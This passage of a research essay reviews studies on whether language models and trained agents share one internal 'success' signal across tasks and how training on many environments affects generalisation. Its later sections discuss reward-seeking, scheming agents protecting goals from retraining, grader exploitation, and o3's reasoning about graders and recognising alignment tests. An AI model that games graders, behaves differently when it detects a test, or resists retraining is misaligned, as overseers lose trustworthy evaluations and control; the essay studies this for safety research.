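The tests outside the game are more informative. On 455 problems from AIME, an American school mathematics competition, readings along the axis were lower in solutions where Qwen changed course with words like "Wait", and they dropped sharply just before the change. Steering towards high value reduced this backtracking and made Qwen more likely to say that a partial solution would turn out to be correct, while steering towards low value did the reverse. When the researchers instead asked whether the answer was incorrect, steering towards high value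 made "yes" less likely, so the axis is not just a preference for saying yes.

On 225 programming problems, readings were usually higher for a correct solution than for a damaged version of it. Both versions address the same problem, so differences in difficulty can't explain the gap. But the readings separated correct solutions most clearly from versions with shuffled lines, followed by versions with variable names shortened to single letters. They separated working code from code with actual bugs less clearly. A program with one-letter variable names still works, so the axis seems to respond partly to whether code looks normal.

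The preference-training experiments are better evidence of a link between tasks. The researchers trained 50 copies of the model to prefer one word, such as "grapefruit". Before training, that word had the highest reading among the options in 21% of trials, which is close to chance. After training, this rose to 36.2%. The researchers then asked 20 of these models to solve programming problems using the preferred word in the names of functions and variables. The models wrote shorter programs with fewer comments, as Qwen did when steered towards high value. Words that models had learned to avoid had the opposite effect. We would expect a preference learned in a word game to affect coding in this way if both tasks draw on a common signal.

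Even when tasks share an axis, confidence may not spread from one to another. After fine-tuning on GSM8K (school word problems) or on a set of science questions, Qwen's readings rose for correct answers from the same benchmark but not for answers from a different mathematics benchmark. An agent could use a common scale for success in the maze and the shop without maze training changing its readings in the shop.

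Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that they worked mainly with one model, that they chose tests where they had strong expectations about the result, and that an axis built from a single kind of game may contain quirks of that game. They did not investigate whether the axis came from pretraining or later training. However, they found that Qwen's low readings on politically sensitive questions and high readings on narrowly specified requests were absent in the base model. Later training therefore affects what counts as going well, even if the axis itself came from pretraining.

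They consider their findings consistent with the functional welfare axis. Both directions affect confidence and backtracking, so the two may be largely the same. Measuring the angle between them in one model would test this much better.

### Correctness directions that point different ways

The contrary evidence comes from *Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026), which fitted a separate direction for each task. The researchers gave five models, each with 1 to 8 billion parameters, questions paired with right and wrong answers. To find each direction, they subtracted the average activation for wrong answers from the average for right ones, usually using fifty questions. The tasks were ARC-Challenge (school science questions), the biology section of MMLU, and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions).

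Within each model, the cosine similarity between any two directions was at most 0.31, and most were below 0.17. The main exceptions were Gemma-2-2B, with 0.30 between ARC and TruthfulQA and 0.25 between ARC and biology, and Qwen-2.5-7B, with 0.31 between ARC and biology. In Llama-3.1-8B, none was above 0.10. Larger models were not consistently more unified. The directions were closer together in the large Qwen model than in the small one, but they were furthest apart in the larger Llama.

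Armstrong and colleagues also used the ARC direction to pick answers on other tests. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with picking the model's highest-probability answer.

| Test | Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | +24.3 | +20.3 | +6.3 |
| MMLU biology | +20.4 | +19.7 | +5.0 |
| MMLU chemistry | +4.9 | +8.4 | −4.4 |
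| MMLU world history | +13.5 | +22.4 | +6.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible ending) | −11.0 | −16.7 | −26.7 |
| TruthfulQA | +4.8 | +12.9 | +8.6 |
| TruthfulQA, using its own direction | +41.5 | +38.1 | +44.9 |

TruthfulQA provides the best evidence of separate codes. The direction learned from TruthfulQA works extremely well on that dataset, so the information is present, but the ARC direction captures little of it. However, correct answers on TruthfulQA may tend to be more cautiously worded, and its direction could have learned this difference in wording.

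The low cosines for biology are much weaker evidence. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the ARC direction improved accuracy on biology by 20.4 points, while biology's own direction didn't improve it. Armstrong and colleagues attribute this to having few biology examples, some of them unclear. A direction that noisy will be nearly perpendicular to almost anything, whether or not the two subjects share a success signal. HellaSwag has a similar problem, since its own direction did worse than the model's probabilities in two of the three models.

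*No Answer Needed* found a different pattern of transfer. Across six models, a question-only direction fitted on trivia predicted success with an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.88 on naming the country a city is in and 0.78 to 0.86 on simple sums, but only 0.50 to 0.60 on GSM8K's word problems. Directions fitted on the smaller datasets were mostly perpendicular to one another, although directions in Llama 3.3 70B, the largest model, transferred well between more pairs of datasets than those in the other models.

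The results on simple sums suggest that the division is not between facts and numbers. A model can probably recall the answer to "5 plus 2" much as it recalls the name of a capital city, whereas a word problem takes several steps.

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) controlled the number of steps directly. They fitted probes to tell true statements from false ones in four models, reporting mainly on Llama-3.1-8B. Probes transferred well between plain facts about cities, negated facts and pairs of facts, but did much worse on statements that required counting how many of five cities are in a given country. A probe fitted on the two-city version of the counting task scored 0.57 on the five-city version, compared with 0.82 for a probe fitted on the five-city version itself. Probes fitted on sums with two operations stayed below 0.65 on sums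 with three. Activations for true and false statements were also less clearly separated when the statements were harder, so some of these failures may reflect a weak signal rather than a separate representation of truth.

The most recent comparison, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026), also covers the most tasks, with 25 kinds of problem including logic, dates, navigation and wordplay. Mehrafarin and Konstas had two models reason through these problems step by step. They copied activations from individual points in the reasoning into a second run where the model had to answer immediately, and recorded whether it now answered correctly. They then used a probe to predict, from an activation alone, whether inserting it would correct the answer.

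Within tasks, these probes had a mean AUROC of 0.84 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.80 on Qwen 2.5 7B. Applied to the other 24 tasks, the probes beat chance in 587 of the 600 pairings for both models, but only modestly. The mean AUROC was 0.71 on Llama and 0.67 on Qwen for tasks of the same type, and 0.65 and 0.62 for tasks of different types. On Llama, transfer to and from arithmetic was weakest.

So something carries over between nearly all of these tasks, but it might not be a success signal. An activation can contain enough information to produce the right answer without representing that the attempt is going well. Activations late in the reasoning are probably more likely to rescue the answer, in which case a signal for "nearly finished" could also transfer between tasks.

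### Different quantities, prompts and layers

The studies probably disagree partly because they measure different things. In the maze and the guessing game, an assistant pursues a goal and gets feedback on its progress. Armstrong and colleagues studied signals of whether an answer supplied by someone else is right, and Poulis and colleagues studied signals of whether a sentence is true. A three-job agent could have one signal for its own progress and several for these other judgments. But the functional welfare axis also tracks correct answers on MMLU, so the two kinds of signal can't be completely separate.

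Asking a model to judge statements also changes the directions that probes find. Poulis and colleagues compared probes fitted on bare statements with probes fitted after asking the model whether the same statements were correct. For simple facts, the two sets of directions were almost perpendicular, even though the model and the facts were the same. Probes fitted with differently worded requests were highly similar to each other. Asking also improved transfer in some cases. Probes fitted on sums with two operations transferred only weakly to facts about cities without a request, but scored 0.96 with one. An agent in training always has a task to do, so its representations of success might be more alike across tasks than directions taken from a model that is only reading statements.

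Results also depend on the choice of layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, probes could detect whether simple facts were true from early layers, but they could do this for arithmetic and counting only from much later layers. Probes fitted on ordinary facts in layers 4 to 10 almost always ranked false negated statements above true ones, but this problem disappeared in the middle layers. Jiang and colleagues' value axis also changed sharply after layer 13 of Qwen3-8B, becoming nearly perpendicular to its earlier direction. *No Answer Needed* chose its layer using only trivia questions, which could have put GSM8K at a disadvantage.

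Studies also differ in which tokens they take activations from. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) describes two common choices, the last token of the text and the average over the whole response. The value axis uses averages over many tokens, while most of the correctness studies use the last token, where the wording and format of the answer may matter more. When Armstrong and colleagues applied their ARC direction to freely written answers to trivia questions, it did no better than taking the model's first choice.

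None of these explanations accounts for the gap between ARC and TruthfulQA, where the model, prompt format and extraction method were the same, so some of the differences between tasks are probably real.

### A weak common part under strong private ones

A model could have a general success signal and still produce nearly perpendicular directions when researchers fit them one task at a time. As in the value-head example, a common part $s$ with perpendicular private parts three times as long gives a cosine of 0.1 between tasks, typical of what Armstrong and colleagues found. If we average the directions from $K$ tasks, the common parts add up while the private parts partly cancel. When each private part is $r$ times as long as $s$, the average direction $\bar{v}$ satisfies

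$$\cos(\bar{v}, s) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + r^2/K}}$$

With $r = 3$, a direction from a single task has a cosine of 0.32 with the common part, while an average over fifty tasks has a cosine of 0.92. Jiang and colleagues built the value axis from games with fifty different criteria, so it may have isolated a common signal that a direction fitted on ARC alone would miss. But the criteria all come from the same game, so averaging would also preserve anything peculiar to it.

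This can't explain the functional welfare axis, which came from one maze. The maze's design may have had a similar effect in a different way, because a success direction can pick up much less task-specific content from meaningless emoji than from science questions.

Fitting one probe on several datasets should help for the same reason, and it does. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) fitted probes for answer correctness on five question-answering datasets. Probes fitted on one dataset scored between 0.39 and 0.66 on the others. Probes fitted on several datasets together scored between 0.73 and 0.91 on chat-tuned models with at least a billion parameters. Poulis and colleagues cite earlier work by Junteng Liu and others, whose probes generalised better after training on more than 40 datasets. The models did not change in either case, so these improvements show that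 a narrow probe can easily miss a signal that works more widely.

A joint probe can also succeed by adding up unrelated directions, so these scores don't prove that the tasks share a signal. A direction that works on a task it wasn't built from is better evidence. The value axis did so on mathematics and code, and Mehrafarin and Konstas's probes did so more weakly in nearly every pairing.

Transfer that is much stronger in one direction than the other is another sign of partial sharing. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) fitted error-detection probes on trivia questions and on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. On trivia, the MNLI probe had an AUROC of 0.934, compared with 0.986 for trivia's own probe. On MNLI, the trivia probe scored only 0.587, compared with 0.868 for MNLI's own probe. If we convert these scores to signal-to-noise ratios, the MNLI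 probe reached about 69% of the ratio of trivia's own probe, while the trivia probe reached about 20% of the ratio of MNLI's own.

If noise were equal in all directions and each probe pointed along its task's difference between averages, both percentages would equal the cosine between the probes and therefore match. Their mismatch is consistent with a shared component that is fairly easy to detect in the MNLI direction but obscured by task-specific components in the trivia direction. The paper also infers that the two tasks share a general error-detection signal. It reports no such overlap in signals of whether the model could correct its mistake, and suggests that correction depends on knowledge specific to each task.

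Mehrafarin and Konstas's steering results illustrate how much of a success-related direction can be specific to a single question. For each question, they built a direction mostly from the activations that had corrected its answer, partly subtracting those that had not. Turning Llama's activation towards this direction before it answered raised average accuracy from 46% to 85%. When they used the average of these directions over all the questions in a task, accuracy stayed at 46%. This doesn't rule out a common signal, because a general success signal wouldn't supply the answer to a particular sum. The question-specific directions presumably work because they carry information about the answer, which averaging removes.

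Many language models most likely start with a fairly weak common success signal, alongside larger ones specific to particular kinds of task. The evidence for the common signal is strongest in Qwen models. Most of these studies used models with 14 billion parameters or fewer, far smaller than today's leading models.

### What is left for more environments to do

If that reading is right, reinforcement learning could make success representations more alike even if environment diversity had no effect. Suppose the three-job agent's starting model has success directions for the maze and the shop whose private parts are three times as long as their common part, so their cosine is 0.1. If training in each environment strengthens the common part until it is as long as the private one, the cosine rises to 0.5. Each environment would strengthen the existing signal in this way whether or not the agent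 also trained in the other.

Training in more environments could shrink the task-specific parts of the success signal, for example because an agent with little practice in each environment has to rely on the shared signal it already has. It could also teach the agent to act on the shared signal in more situations. Either effect would have to appear as a difference between agents trained from the same starting model on different numbers of environments.

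Diversity might even hinder attachment if total training is fixed. In Africa's replication, the reward and punishment vectors were not yet opposed after 100 steps in Qwen3-14B, and they never became opposed in the Llama model that failed to master the maze. An agent that splits the same training across three hundred environments may master only some of them, and the rest could remain unconnected to a success signal the model had from the beginning.

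## What is known about language models trained on different numbers of environments?

Several teams have trained language models in different numbers of environments, and they generally find that models trained in more environments do better in unfamiliar ones. But these studies measure behaviour. None reports using a probe or any other method to look for a success representation in the activations, so they don't show whether diversity makes success representations more alike.

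### From one environment to two thousand

*RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2026) provides the best-controlled comparison. They wrote 400 environments, each a program that generates problems of one kind, such as sorting a list or solving a Sudoku, and checks the answers. They trained models on sets of 1, 4, 16 and 256 environments. The first set contained only multiplication, the second added division, sorting and a mathematical game, and each larger set contained all the smaller ones. They tested the models on 2,500 problems from 50 other environments.

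They repeated this with four starting models, one with 7 billion parameters and three with 1.5 billion. In every case, training on a larger set led to higher accuracy in the unfamiliar environments. The results appear as curves, without final numerical scores.

The training setup was the same for every set of environments, so a model with more environments got less practice in each. With 128 problems per training step, a model with one environment had trained on 51,200 multiplication problems after 400 steps, while a model with 256 environments had trained on an average of 200 from each. A shared success code should be most useful to the model with 256 environments, but so should anything else it can reuse.

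Other things varied along with the number of environments. Problems in an environment got harder once the model was solving 90% of those at its current level, so some models faced harder problems than others. The larger sets were also more varied, and there was only one set of each size, so we can't separate the effect of the number of environments from the effect of which ones were chosen. The largest set, with 256 environments, also contained some that were very similar to test environments. For example, it included different versions of the skyscraper and countdown puzzles used in the test, and neither version was in the smaller sets.

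All 400 environments also share a format in which the model reads a problem and writes an answer, so they differ from each other much less than a maze and a shop do.

More data alone probably doesn't explain the gains, because the multiplication environment can generate as many problems as training needs. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also found that more problems of the same kind had limited value. When Qwen3-8B was trained on 81,000 real coding problems instead of 25,000, its performance still levelled off early.

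Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) covered a much wider range in *Agent-World*, with 0, 10, 100, 500, 1,000 and 1,978 environments. Each environment pairs a database with tools for reading or changing it, and tasks take more than 20 turns on average. Across four tests of tool use, the average score rose from 18.4% with no environments to 38.5% with all of them. It rose sharply between 10 and 100 environments and between 100 and 500, with smaller gains after that.

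The 18.4% is the score of the starting model, Qwen3-8B, before any of this training, so the 20.1-point rise includes the benefit of training at all. Agent-World's main recipe begins with supervised fine-tuning on 40,000 example runs from a stronger model, which could account for part of the rise. It is unclear from the main description of the scaling experiment whether the number of tasks or training steps stayed the same as environments were added. About half of the average rise came from a single test, web search, where the score went from 7% to 47%.

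A later reproduction of Agent-World scored lower than the original on one of the four tests, which simulates airline customer service. Dong and colleagues reported 26.5% for Qwen3-8B and 40% for their finished 8-billion-parameter agent. *CrossEnv* (Yu, Lan and colleagues, 2026) reported 26% for Qwen3-8B and 18% for its reproduction of the agent. Agent-World's code was not public at the time, so the reproduction may differ from the original, and the test has 50 tasks, so the drop from 26% to 18% is only four tasks. Still, I wouldn't put much weight on the exact size of Agent-World's gains.

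In the third comparison, *EnvFactory* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on 50, 75 and 85 environments. Each run followed the same procedure, supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. Scores on a test of multi-turn tool use rose with the number of environments for all three models.

They describe diminishing returns because going from 50 to 75 environments helped more than going from 75 to 85. But the first step added 25 environments and the second only 10, so we would expect a smaller gain from the second even if every environment were equally useful. It is also unclear whether the smaller sets had fewer training examples. Much of the improvement came before reinforcement learning. With all 85 environments, the 8-billion-parameter model improved from 41.25% to 46.5% after supervised fine-tuning, then to 49% after reinforcement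 learning.

### Which environments, and in what order

The number of environments is a poor guide to performance when they come from different sources. In a comparison by Xu and colleagues, Qwen3-8B averaged 29.23 across four benchmarks without further training and 33.40 after training in their 85 environments. A published version trained in 526 environments from another project, AWM, averaged 28.65, slightly below the original model. The training methods also differed, so the difference in scores may not be due entirely to the environments.

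*Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* shows how much the choice of environment can matter. It trained a separate copy of a model in each of five environments and tested every copy in all five. The table shows the change in score, in percentage points, for the 7-billion-parameter model.

| Trained in | Web shop | Search questions | Crafting game | Household tasks | Grid world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
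| Web shop | +57.9 | +2.1 | +7.1 | −2.4 | +12.2 |
| Search questions | +18.5 | +14.9 | +1.6 | −9.8 | +13.3 |
| Crafting game | +9.7 | +1.0 | +47.3 | +4.9 | +11.0 |
| Household tasks | +5.7 | −1.6 | +2.5 | +65.4 | +5.9 |
| Grid world | −18.3 | −1.8 | +5.6 | +1.6 | +21.8 |

On average, a copy gained about 41 points in its own environment and 3.4 in the others. The worst case was the copy trained in the grid world, whose score in the web shop fell from 28.59 to 10.25. The grid world lists the available actions at every step, and the researchers think this copy came to rely on that list.

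They also trained models in two environments, one after the other. Training in the grid world and then on search questions gave a score in the crafting game 15.63 points higher than the reverse order. Both models had trained in the same two environments, so the number of environments can't explain the difference. Training in all five environments one at a time gave similar results to training in them mixed together, but this left no unfamiliar environment for testing.

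Yu and colleagues instead varied whether each task spanned several environments. In one example, an agent books a flight and a hotel, then has to choose a restaurant that fits the arrival time and the hotel's location. They trained two copies of the same fine-tuned Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning, one on tasks within single environments and the other on tasks that crossed environments.

| Test | Before reinforcement learning | Single-environment tasks | Cross-environment tasks |
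|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | 8.5% | 8.8% | 11.5% |
| Shopping with constraints | 3.3% | 6.7% | 7.5% |
| General assistant work | 16.9% | 15.4% | 20.0% |
| Meeting all of a task's goals together | 1.7% | 0.0% | 8.3% |

The second copy did better throughout, although its lead in shopping was only about one task in 120. The researchers compared how tasks use environments, but did not vary the number of environments in a controlled way. They also don't say whether the two copies trained on the same number of tasks.

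Tasks that span several environments might encourage a shared representation of success. For example, an agent booking a flight, a hotel and a restaurant has to judge whether the bookings are working out together. But the agent could also complete the task by checking each booking separately, without representing their success in a common way.

### What could be improving

Better scores in unfamiliar environments could have several causes other than a shared representation of success. The simplest is that the model learns to follow instructions about output format, which helps because in RLVE an answer that the checker can't read usually earns the lowest reward. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because one of the starting models also did better with more environments, even though it had already had over 20,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning on mathematics, code, logic and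 other problems.

Better tool use probably explains some of the gains in Agent-World and EnvFactory, whose training and test environments all involve calling tools. An agent that has learned to read an unfamiliar tool's description and fill in its arguments correctly will do better on almost all of these tests.

Planning probably contributes too. Yu and colleagues checked recorded runs for whether agents correctly used information from one service in a later step with another. The agent trained on cross-environment tasks did so in 11.7% of cases, compared with 1.7% for the agent trained within single environments. It also completed more of the later steps (33.3% versus 28.3%).

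Some agents learn better ways to explore. In the web shop, the untrained model tended to paste the customer's entire request into the search box. After training on search questions, it searched for the important details and found the right product. An agent trained on household tasks didn't learn this skill. When given a search question, it repeated nearly the same search, got the same results each time, and failed.

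A shared success signal might prevent failures like that last one. The recorded actions fit two explanations. The agent may not have detected that its searches were failing, perhaps because its success signal worked only in the household environment. Or it may have detected the failure but had no other strategy to try.

The same problem affects the study's wider analysis of errors. The researchers used GPT-5-mini to sort failed runs into eight types, and more than 10% in every setting involved "confirmation bias". They take this to mean that trained agents become overconfident and stop checking their work. An agent could behave this way whether it has one inaccurate success signal for every environment or several inaccurate ones. Training could also teach an agent what graders tend to reward, which might raise its scores in new environments without improving its judgement of the task.

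All of these experiments use GRPO or close variants of it, which don't use a value head, so a shared value head can't have caused any shared representation of success that their models may have developed.

### The same scores with one success direction or three

Better transfer doesn't reveal the internal code, because different codes can produce the same behavior. For example, two copies of the three-job agent could each keep an estimate $z$ of how well the current attempt is going, and turn back when $z$ is negative. The first copy adds $z\,s$ to its activations in every environment, where $s$ is a single success direction. The second adds $z\,u_{\text{maze}}$ in mazes, $z\,u_{\text{code}}$ in repositories and $z\,u_{\text{shop}}$ in shops. These three directions are perpendicular, and each has its own mechanism for turning back.

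Suppose we test both copies on a travel-booking site that neither has seen before. The first copy represents its progress along $s$, as usual. The second represents its progress along $u_{\text{shop}}$, because the site resembles a shop. If both copies compute the same $z$ and otherwise choose actions in the same way, they will turn back at the same moments and get the same score.

The two copies would be easy to tell apart by their activations, because the cosine between the maze and shop success directions is 1 in the first copy and 0 in the second.

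Even a steady rise in held-out scores with the number of environments wouldn't settle the matter. Suppose an agent has a completely separate success code for each training environment, and can handle a new environment only if it closely resembles one of them. If each training environment has an independent 1% chance of being similar enough, the chance that at least one of $N$ environments is similar enough is

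$$1 - 0.99^N$$

This gives 1% for one environment, 4% for four, 15% for sixteen and 92% for 256. With 500 environments it is over 99%, so adding more hardly helps. A fully fragmented agent could therefore produce the pattern in these studies, with large gains at first and smaller ones later. This kind of matching is realistic, since RLVE's training and test sets contain related puzzles.

Poor transfer is just as hard to interpret. The agent trained in the grid world may have recognised that it was failing in the web shop, using the same success direction as before, but couldn't work out a valid action without a list. Held-out scores could still be weak evidence of unification if a shared success code helps agents learn faster. But shared tool use or planning could help in the same way, so we can't determine from the scores alone how much of a gain came from the success code.

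### What other researchers could examine

RLVE offers the best materials for filling this gap. Zeng and colleagues released their code and all 400 environments, and they list which environments belong to each of the four nested sets, so a new study could reuse those sets. The starting models are also openly available. A single training run took 2 to 8 days on eight H100 GPUs, so many research groups could repeat the comparison for one starting model.

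The environments from *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* are better suited to studying progress during a task, because the agent acts over many turns and can change its approach when something goes wrong. Their training framework, AgentGym-RL, is public, and EnvFactory has a public code page.

Researchers could start even sooner by using existing trained models. Yu and colleagues list public checkpoints from several projects, including versions of Qwen3-8B from EnvScaler, AWM and EnvACE. Xu and colleagues report that EnvScaler used 191 environments and AWM used 526. Jiang and colleagues found their value axis in Qwen3-8B, so researchers could check whether that axis is still present in each trained version and whether success directions from different environments have moved closer to it.

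This would show whether training in many environments can change a model's success representations, but not whether the number of environments caused any difference between the checkpoints, because the projects also used different tasks, rewards and training methods.

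## Would a single success code mean that the agent pursues a single general goal?

Suppose the three-job agent passes every test of unification. Its success directions from the maze, the repository and the shop are nearly identical, and steering with any of them makes it persist or turn back in all three. We still couldn't conclude that it has one general goal. That conclusion rests on five claims:

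1. The agent has the same success code in every environment.
2. It uses the code to choose its actions.
3. The code tracks something the agent could be pursuing everywhere, such as success at whatever task it has or the approval of whatever grades it, and not mere confidence.
4. The agent would pursue the same thing in settings unlike its training environments.
5. It would pursue it beyond the current task, for example by resisting changes that would stop it succeeding later.

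Measurements of unification provide evidence only about the first claim. The fifth claim matters most for scheming, because an agent whose goals are limited to its current task has no reason to protect them from future training.

### Using the code, and what it tracks

Steering can support the second claim, depending on which behaviour it changes. A goal determines what the agent tries to achieve, whereas a success code might only make it press on when the reading is high and reconsider when the reading is low. A better test would be to raise the reading while the shopping agent looks at the wrong item, then check whether it buys that item. The value axis failed a similar test in Qwen3-8B.

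The third claim is harder to check, because researchers usually fit success directions to the grader's scores. In most training runs, the grader approves when the task is done, and a capable agent is confident when things are going well, so the same direction could track task success, the grader's approval or the agent's confidence. Separating them requires unusual runs in which they differ. For example, the coding agent might repair a program correctly but fail a faulty test, or leave the bug in and pass a weak one. A code for task success would be high only after the correct repair, and a code for the grader's approval only after the weak test. Impossible tasks would help rule out confidence, since an agent can be confident that it will fail.

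Some models seem to represent their graders. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, summarise what Anthropic found in its model Claude Fable 5. Linear probes showed that the model represents environments differently depending on how easy they are to exploit for reward. This distinction grew over training, and steering against the model's representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward. A representation connected with grading can therefore affect what a model does, but it might not be the model's success direction, and it might differ from one environment to another.

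An agent is reward-seeking if it acts on beliefs about what its grader favours, but agents can also earn high reward without such beliefs. *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that reinforcement-learning agents do not, in general, optimise reward. Rewarding an agent for picking up trash reinforces whatever led it to recognise the trash and put it away, which the agent can do without thinking about reward.

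### A toy model of reward-seeking

*Physics of RL*, a post from March 2026, makes the clearest argument that environment diversity could produce a general motive. It accepts that an agent can do well without ever representing reward, and examines when training would favour reward-seeking anyway.

The model sorts every attempt at a task into two types. In a reward-seeking attempt, the agent reasons about how to get reward and acts on that reasoning. In any other attempt it relies on local skill, meaning habits that work in that environment. The expected reward in environment $i$ is

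$$R_i = p_i\,s_i + (1 - p_i)\,l_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that an attempt is reward-seeking, $s_i$ is the average reward when it is, and $l_i$ is the average reward when it isn't. Say the three-job agent reasons about reward in one maze attempt in a thousand, and averages 0.6 points when it does and 0.2 when it doesn't. Its expected reward is 0.2004.

The difference $s_i - l_i$, here 0.4, is the skill gap. While the gap is positive, training makes reward-seeking attempts more common. Training also improves both skills, each in proportion to how often the agent uses it, and either can eventually become perfect. Learnability is how much a skill, or the tendency to reason about reward, changes with a given amount of practice. Transfer is how much a change in one environment carries over to the others.

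With a single environment, whether reward-seeking or local skill prevails depends on where each starts and how fast it improves. Reward-seeking is rare at first, so nearly all the practice goes to local skill, which may erase any initial advantage of reward-seeking before reward-seeking becomes common. Reward-seeking can prevail if it starts with an advantage and local skill improves slowly enough, or if it starts without one but improves fast enough to overtake local skill.

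More environments change the speeds. In the simplest version, all environments are alike and the effects of transfer add up. If every change passes a fraction $c$ of its effect to each other environment, then with $N$ environments it happens

$$k = 1 + (N - 1)\,c$$

times as fast as with one. For 49 environments, $k$ is 25 when $c$ is 0.5, but only about 1.5 when $c$ is 0.01. Adding environments therefore favours whichever pattern transfers better.

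If that is reward-seeking, it dominates by the end of training when the number of environments exceeds a threshold, the critical diversity. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the higher this threshold is. The post finds that this relationship is close to a straight line on a log-log plot.

A simplified calculation shows where such a line could come from. Suppose the skill gap stays at $\Delta$ until local skill catches up at time $T$. In Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, a later analysis by a research group, the gradient update for each option is its current probability times its advantage over the average. For a rare pattern with probability $p$, starting at $p_0$, this gives roughly

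$$\frac{dp}{dt} = k\,\Delta\,p^2, \qquad \frac{1}{p(t)} = \frac{1}{p_0} - k\,\Delta\,t$$

Reward-seeking increases sharply when the right-hand side of the second equation gets close to zero. This happens in time only if $k\Delta T$ exceeds $1/p_0$.

### The same race with different transfer

Suppose $p_0 = 0.001$, $\Delta = 0.4$ and $T = 100$, in arbitrary units of training. With one environment, $k\Delta T$ is 40, far below the 1,000 it would have to exceed, so local skill wins easily.

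Now suppose the graders have a lot in common. Asking what the checker will look at helps in mazes, repositories and shops, while knowing the layout of one maze helps only in that maze. Transfer is $c = 0.5$ for the tendency to reason about reward and zero for local skill. Then $k\Delta T$ reaches 1,000 at 49 environments, so with more than 49, reward-seeking takes over before local skill can catch up. If reward-seeking started out ten times rarer, the critical diversity would be 499, about ten times higher.

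The result reverses if ordinary skills transfer and reward-seeking doesn't. Reading error messages and checking the last step might help in every environment, while graders might differ so much that a guess about one is useless for the next. If local skill has a $c$ of 0.5 and reward-seeking has a $c$ of 0.01, then with 49 environments reward-seeking grows 1.5 times as fast as before, but local skill closes the gap 25 times sooner. $k\Delta T$ therefore falls from 40 to about 2.4, which makes reward-seeking less likely than it was with fewer environments.

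The post also simulates environments that differ from one another, with more transfer between similar ones. Reward-seeking again rises with diversity, assuming that it helps on average and transfers at least as well as direct skills. The main hypothesis depends heavily on that assumption, and the post does not measure transfer in real models.

The same mathematics could apply to the habit of consulting a general success signal. More environments would favour that habit if it transferred better than environment-specific habits. But the model doesn't represent activations, so reward-seeking could prevail even in an agent that recognises each grader's approval with a separate code.

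### Arithmetic transfers too

One reader of the post concluded that transfer across environments can't define reward-seeking, because arithmetic probably transfers well and isn't reward-seeking. Another agreed, guessing that most of the abstract reasoning skills we want are just as general without being hacky. This seems right, so if success codes became more alike as the number of environments grew, the cause could be a general habit of checking one's work rather than reward-seeking.

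The reader who brought up arithmetic also wanted the model to include a penalty for learning each skill. If reward-seeking works everywhere, learning one general skill incurs a smaller penalty than learning hundreds of local ones, and training should favour it however rare it was at first. But if reward-seeking depends on local skill in every environment, it may not be worth learning. Knowing that the grader checks the basket doesn't help an agent that can't search the shop. A footnote in the post considers a version where reward-seeking attempts benefit from local skill but not the reverse. This makes reward-seeking easier to reach, though this version doesn't include a penalty for learning either.

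A third reader thought the post formalised the basic dynamics well, but suggested that drives specific to one context might make the best strategies there more obvious and easier to learn. The reader accepted that thinking about reward might also help an agent find effective strategies.

The author and a reader also disagreed about what reward-seeking is. The author said he or she only wanted to distinguish taking actions that lead to high reward from thinking about the grading process and optimising for that. A reward-seeker might still behave well outside training by asking what a good grader would reward there, so the distinction doesn't separate good behaviour from bad. The reader objected that it conflates whether an agent plans ahead with whether it treats the grading process as part of the world it can change. For example, a health assistant rewarded for its user's step count could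 plan to force the user to exercise while treating its own reward signal as fixed. The objection matters here because a worrying general goal requires planning, and $p_i$ doesn't measure planning.

The paper acknowledges the model's other weaknesses. The model assumes that every attempt is wholly one type or the other, that transfers simply add up, that a single number captures the tendency to seek reward, and that improving local skill does not improve reward-seeking skill. The paper advises against relying too heavily on the details until someone tests them in language models where researchers can measure, or even set, the skill gap and the transfer.

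### What o3 wrote about its graders

The best evidence that reinforcement learning can increase attention to grading comes from o3, a language model that OpenAI trained on capabilities before any safety training. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen of Apollo Research and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI examined the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, at different points in that training. They looked for "metagaming", or reasoning about feedback or oversight from outside the task's scenario. In one test, a model filling in a log reasoned about how the dataset's scoring would assess whether its entries were believable.

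Metagaming increased in alignment tests, difficult engineering tasks and games. A narrower kind, in which the model recognises an alignment test, rose from 2% to 20.6% of samples on alignment tests, although this part of training included no alignment environments. It stayed at zero on the engineering tasks, so the model had not started labelling every task an alignment test. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, because in the log-filling test metagaming rose steadily while the length of the reasoning hardly changed.

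Metagaming looks like a general habit, since it appeared in such different tests. But Schoen and Nitishinskaya varied the tests, not the number of training environments. Their main comparison follows one training run over time, though newer runs showed similar increases in metagaming. They also didn't find that more metagaming led to consistently better or worse behaviour. In several tests, the rate of misaligned actions was high throughout.

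A model that writes about a grader isn't necessarily trying to please it. The shorter account of *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026) points out that a model can reason about oversight, or metagame, and then ignore what the grader prefers. A model can also seek reward without metagaming if it learns what the grader wants from the task itself.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

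To measure reward-seeking directly, Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, changed models' beliefs about the grader and tested whether their behaviour changed to match. They fine-tuned a model on thousands of synthetic documents, such as news articles, internal memos and academic papers, describing a world in which the grader prefers one style of code. They chose this over the simpler method of stating the preference in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve the prompt or recognise a test.

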